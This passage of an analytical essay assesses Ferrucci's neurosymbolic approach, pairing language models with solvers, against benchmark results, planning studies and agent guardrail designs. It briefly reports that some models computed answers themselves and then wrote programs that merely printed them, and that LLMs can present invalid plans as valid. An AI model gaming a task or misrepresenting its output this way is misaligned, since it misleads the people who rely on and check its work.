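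It is also unclear how much the reasoning engine contributed. The researchers did not run Cora with the engine switched off, so better search and more careful citation might explain most of the result. Some of the paper's "representative" questions require no chain of reasoning, such as one about synonyms of the gene name CHEK2. A second list of 25 questions is closer to Cora's purpose and includes "How does psilocybin impact depression?"

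Ferrucci's calculation about compounding errors also applies to Cora. If an answer depends on a chain of five claims, and each independently has a 94% chance of being supported, all five are supported only about 73% of the time. The engine cannot improve on this because it takes the extracted facts as given.

### LLM-ARC: a solver as critic

The company's third test automated more of the specification. It used LLM-ARC, the prototype in which GPT-4 translates logic problems into programs and writes tests for them. Kalyanpur and colleagues ran it on FOLIO, a public set of short reasoning problems in English. Each problem gives a few statements and a conclusion, and the system must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

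Given the statement that no baked sweets are spicy, a test might add a baked sweet and check that the program infers it is not spicy. The solver runs the program and the tests. If either fails, the solver returns an explanation and GPT-4 tries again, up to four times. For the best version, the researchers trained GPT-4 on 918 examples of successful translations and corrections from this loop.

| System | Accuracy on FOLIO |
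|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 74.1% |
| GPT-4, trained on 1,001 FOLIO examples | 80.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with solver, 8 examples, no tests | 74.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with solver, 8 examples, with tests | 81.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with solver, 20 examples, with tests | 85.8% |
| GPT-4 with solver and tests, trained on the loop | 88.3% |

The fourth row is the most surprising. With eight examples and no tests, GPT-4 Turbo with a solver did barely better than GPT-4 Turbo reasoning step by step in English. The percentages match a set of 197 problems (the paper gives 203 in one place and 204 in another), so the difference is a single problem. The solver helped little until the programs it ran were better. Adding tests raised the score by 6.6 points. Of the two trained systems, the one with the solver and tests scored 7.6 points higher, or about 15 problems,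 which is a solid gain but far smaller than the gap in the planning tests.

About 84% of the final programs passed all their own tests, but 88% gave the right answer, so at least nine were right despite failing a test. Retrying stopped helping after the second attempt. In roughly a third of the cases where the answer was wrong and a test still failed, GPT-4 had resubmitted the same program unchanged. Kalyanpur and colleagues called 88.3% a new record, but the previous best, 78.9%, was on an earlier version of FOLIO.

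### Tests by other researchers

Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated any of the three tests. The first two would be hard to repeat because Cogent is proprietary and the company's contract forbids it from naming the university. LLM-ARC would be easier to repeat, since its solver is free and the researchers published their prompts.

Other groups have tested similar designs, with mixed results. Ishay and Lee tested five LLMs, whose average accuracy over the benchmarks was 78.0% with a solver and 51.3% without one. The gain was largest on unconventional sudoku puzzles, where accuracy rose from 8% to 60%. On a benchmark that states which rule overrides which, the models did slightly better alone. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) reports consistent improvements from training LLMs with a solver's feedback, which agrees with the result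 for LLM-ARC's trained version.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, reached a less favourable conclusion on tasks closer to the company's own, including trip planning and meeting scheduling. They tested six LLMs on four kinds of problem. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem, the LLM did worse when it wrote a program to find the answer than when it answered directly. Most of the errors in meaning that they examined by hand were wrongly stated constraints, such as a meeting with the wrong hours, which a solver cannot detect. Some models worked out an answer themselves and then wrote a program that only printed it.

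In these studies, an LLM writes a new specification for every problem and no person checks it. Elemental Cognition's planning applications instead reuse one set of rules that people have reviewed. This should prevent many of the errors that Amonkar and colleagues found, but not those where the LLM misreads an individual request. Chu-Carroll and colleagues did not measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

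## Whether better language models remove the need for a separate reasoning engine

The obvious objection to Elemental Cognition's tests is that GPT-4 was an early model and later ones can do the reasoning themselves. Nobody seems to have published this objection to Ferrucci by name, so the case against him has to come from more general writing about AI. His position also combines three claims that better models would affect differently: that LLMs reason badly, that nobody can rely on them to be right every time, and that something other than the LLM should check their answers.

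### The scaling argument

Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial, error and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and more general methods that used far more computation overtook those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton warns researchers against building "how we think we think" into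 their programs.

Ferrucci's design looks like what Sutton warns against. It separates language, logic and data according to a theory of how thinking works, and experts write its rules by hand. If Sutton is right, a large enough network with enough training should eventually find a better arrangement by itself.

But Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, and a solver like Clasp is a search program. It contains no knowledge of airlines until someone adds it. The fare rules also differ from a grandmaster's feel for a chess position, because oneworld sets them and can change them at any time. A system can't discover them through more computation, so an LLM would have to read them too. The bitter lesson is mainly an argument against the fixed division of labour, in which the LLM may only translate and the engine may only reason.

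Sutton doubts that LLMs are the general method he had in mind. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs use massive computation but also absorb a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But these doubts do little to support Ferrucci's case. Sutton told Patel that mathematics differs from learning about the physical world and is "more like standard planning", where a system can have a definite goal. Preparing itineraries and staff rosters is also planning of this kind.

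### Planning and proof

Ferrucci conceded that he might be wrong and that machine learning might one day overcome its limits in Steve Lohr's newspaper profile of August 2022, which *Elemental Cognition is ready to deploy hybrid AI technology in practical systems* excerpts. By April 2024 he sounded surer, telling Life Stories that his company's vision had "ended up being right with a vengeance". The first reasoning models appeared later that year.

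The best evidence on what better language models changed is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). A planning task gives a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and asks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, a truck in Paris may have to deliver a package to London. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, and gave them to LLMs and to classical planners, which are specialised search programs. The LLMs had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan they produced.

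In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes hints an LLM could use, such as the word "truck".

| System | Type | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | LLM | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
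| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The models received the tasks in a formal language, so the test covers only the job that Ferrucci gives to the engine, not translation from English. The best LLM did about as well as programs built only for that job. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. At the 90% accuracy per step that Ferrucci once called charitable, a 200-step plan would succeed less than once in a billion attempts.

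Having seen similar puzzles in training might have helped Gemini, but recognising them can't have made much difference to how well it handled random names. Its written reasoning often identified the original puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight domains, and never in the other four. Yet in each group of domains, Gemini solved a net seven fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones.

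The classical planners keep some clear advantages. They solved all 45 elevator-scheduling tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36, and the best planner led by 34 to 16 on tasks about coordinating planetary rovers. They typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while the LLMs need clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. Classical planners still have a "decisive advantage" in the harder task of finding the shortest plan, which matters for a company that promises its customers the best itinerary and not just a valid one. Nobody appears to have rerun the company's own workforce, travel and degree problems on a reasoning model, but GPT-4's low scores on them are now weak evidence of what an LLM can do.

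*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, had pointed the other way. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each one gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room for more.

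In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the LLM Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) found that the researchers had made a serious mistake by marking the models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Lawsen also blamed limits on output length, since a 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves. This explanation is weaker because, by Lawsen's own estimate, the limits allowed for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short, which may be true but wouldn't help a customer who needed the whole list of moves.

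When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models got the 15-disk puzzle right in a small number of trials. The solution is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it. This method of writing a program is also very close to what Ferrucci recommends, because the LLM writes the formal instructions and an ordinary computer carries them out.

The Apple study tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are all long out of date. Corrêa and colleagues also used one of its puzzles, rearranging stacks of blocks, in their test, with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of those 45 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 29. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus cites a later experiment in support of the Apple study, in which a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of small Tower of Hanoi tasks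 and the best purely neural model succeeded on 34%. But the neural models in that experiment were built to control robots, so the result is weak evidence about the LLMs a business would use for planning.

In the interview with Sutton, Patel pointed out that an LLM had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. At the 2025 contest, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. One wrong step can ruin such a proof, so a system that does this well can carry out long chains of exact steps. Ferrucci's claim that LLMs reason badly was fair when he made it but is now wrong.

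### Being right every time

A model can solve an olympiad problem and still make mistakes on ordinary ones. Stanford Law School describes current models as "inconsistently correct". This inconsistency matters because an LLM may present an invalid plan as if it were valid. In the planning test, the classical planners also failed on many tasks, but a planner that fails returns no plan. Corrêa and colleagues could discard the LLMs' invalid plans only because they had a separate program to detect them.

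A travel company that relied on an LLM would need a similar check before a customer paid for an itinerary. Ferrucci's complaint about reliability therefore still applies, even though the best LLM in that test solved slightly more tasks than the best planner.

His complaint about hallucination has lost more of its force. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace the problem to two causes. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only guess them if they appeared once or never in its training text. Developers also reward guessing, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

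They propose telling the model how sure it must be to answer and penalising errors accordingly. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At 75%, the penalty is three points, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%.

Watson played under a rule like this. *Jeopardy!* deducts as much for a wrong response as it awards for a right one, so buzzing in gains money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In a podcast for his current employer, Unqork, apparently recorded in 2026, Ferrucci recalled that Watson's confidence estimates were accurate, so answers it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Customers were unimpressed and asked for answers that were always right. He complained that companies now let AI agents (LLMs that carry out tasks by themselves)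 run important processes even though nobody can say how likely the agents are to work.

Language models can learn to decline to answer questions instead of guessing. OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong on 75% of them. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and was wrong on 26%, although it gave slightly fewer correct answers (22% against 24%). The newer model therefore made about two-thirds fewer errors without knowing more. Both are 2025 models tested without a search engine, and error rates depend too much on the questions for any single figure to describe LLMs in general. Still, the comparison weakens Ferrucci's picture of a system that is bound to sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

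Companies that sell AI agents seem to have reached Ferrucci's conclusion about reliability on their own. Salesforce says that its earlier agents, which sent every decision through an LLM, became less reliable as the number of steps grew and sometimes returned to steps a customer had already completed. The version it made generally available in February 2026 separates steps that must run in a fixed way from those that need an LLM's judgement. Salesforce is promoting its own product and gives no error rates, but it had little reason to invent a weakness in its earlier agents.

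### An LLM that calls the solver itself

AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, combines language models with formal logic in a different way. In Ferrucci's design the engine finds the answer, while in AlphaProof a language model helps to find a proof and a proof checker verifies it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. AlphaProof used the best known one, Lean, which is also a programming language for writing mathematics and software. After people translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of the six.

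Software companies can use the same method. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

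These cases support Ferrucci's claim that an LLM's answer needs an independent check, even when the model reasons extremely well, because even a brilliant proof is of limited use if nobody can verify it. But a checker, like an engine, can only confirm what someone has stated formally. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. That would be valuable but narrow, and a reader could easily mistake it for proof that the program is safe in every respect.

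A general-purpose LLM that decides when to use formal tools is a middle option between Ferrucci's design and an LLM working alone. For example, if a traveller asks such an agent for a trip from New York to London, Tokyo and Paris, the agent reads the fare rules, writes them as a logic program and runs a solver on it. If the solver finds no solution, the agent checks which rules conflict. It corrects the program if it has misread a rule, and otherwise tells the traveller what to change. No company has to build a special platform in advance, and the agent can skip the solver for easy questions.

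Ferrucci now recommends something similar. In the Unqork podcast, he said that for "half the problems" people give to LLMs, they should instead ask the LLM to write deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. He called LLMs "super good" at this kind of translation. He wants companies to use LLMs to explore a problem quickly, then turn what they learn into a fixed procedure before taking any action that matters. He would still leave constraint problems to exact algorithms.

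He also accepts that many hard problems are uncertain by nature, including financial markets and medicine, where a drug may work for 75% of patients. In *Introducing the Architecting the AI Enterprise Podcast*, Unqork's summary of the episode, Landon includes understanding natural language among these problems. By that classification, the LLM layers of the sandwich are uncertain too, even if the engine between them is exact.

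Even if an agent writes its own solver program, Ferrucci is right about the need for a reasoning engine, because exact search is still the more efficient and safer way to satisfy two hundred rules. But such an agent weakens the case for a fixed division of labour between the LLM and the engine. If the LLM can choose a solver, write the program and interpret the result, a business may not need Elemental Cognition's months of preparation to get much of the benefit.

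If an agent writes a new program for each request, the business no longer has a set of rules that stays the same from one customer to the next. The agent can also make a new translation error each time, and Amonkar and colleagues found many such errors in the models they tested. An agent that misreads a rule may misread it again when it checks its own work, so the check is less independent than it looks. The natural solution is to have the LLM write the program once, have an expert review it and then reuse it, but this rebuilds most of the sandwich with general-purpose tools.

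Cogent would still have one advantage, which is that an expert can read its rules directly. An expert who cannot read program code would need an LLM to explain it in English, and that explanation may also be wrong. Cogent is worth paying for when a mistake could lead to someone losing a mortgage, but probably not when an afternoon of replanning would fix it.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists several tools the company sells that fit this looser arrangement. Automated reasoning checks in Bedrock, its service for running AI models, turn rules written in natural language into formal ones. AgentCore Policy does the same for rules about which actions an agent may take, such as calling another program. Strata uses Lean to let agents reason formally about code. In each case the agent does the work, while formal logic limits what it may do or tests what it has done.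 AWS has adopted Ferrucci's view that important systems need exact rules, but it leaves much more of the problem-solving to the LLM than he did in 2023.

Ferrucci has moved in the same direction. Robert Landon's *Managed Intelligence* describes a talk Ferrucci gave at Unqork's 2026 conference, in which he recalled that a large travel client of Elemental Cognition wanted its lawyers to approve in advance every phrase its chatbot might produce. In the design he now calls Managed Intelligence, an agent instead proposes an action, and a deterministic layer checks it against the rules a business must not break and blocks or corrects it if it violates one.

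In the LLM sandwich, the engine worked out the answer and the LLM put it into words, whereas in the newer design the LLM may work out what to do and the formal layer mainly has to catch mistakes. The formal layer has less to do, and the approach can be used for problems that nobody could specify completely. But the guarantee is weaker, because the layer can stop only the mistakes that someone thought to forbid. For example, a $500 limit on refunds would stop an agent from paying out $50,000, but not from sending $400 to the wrong customer.
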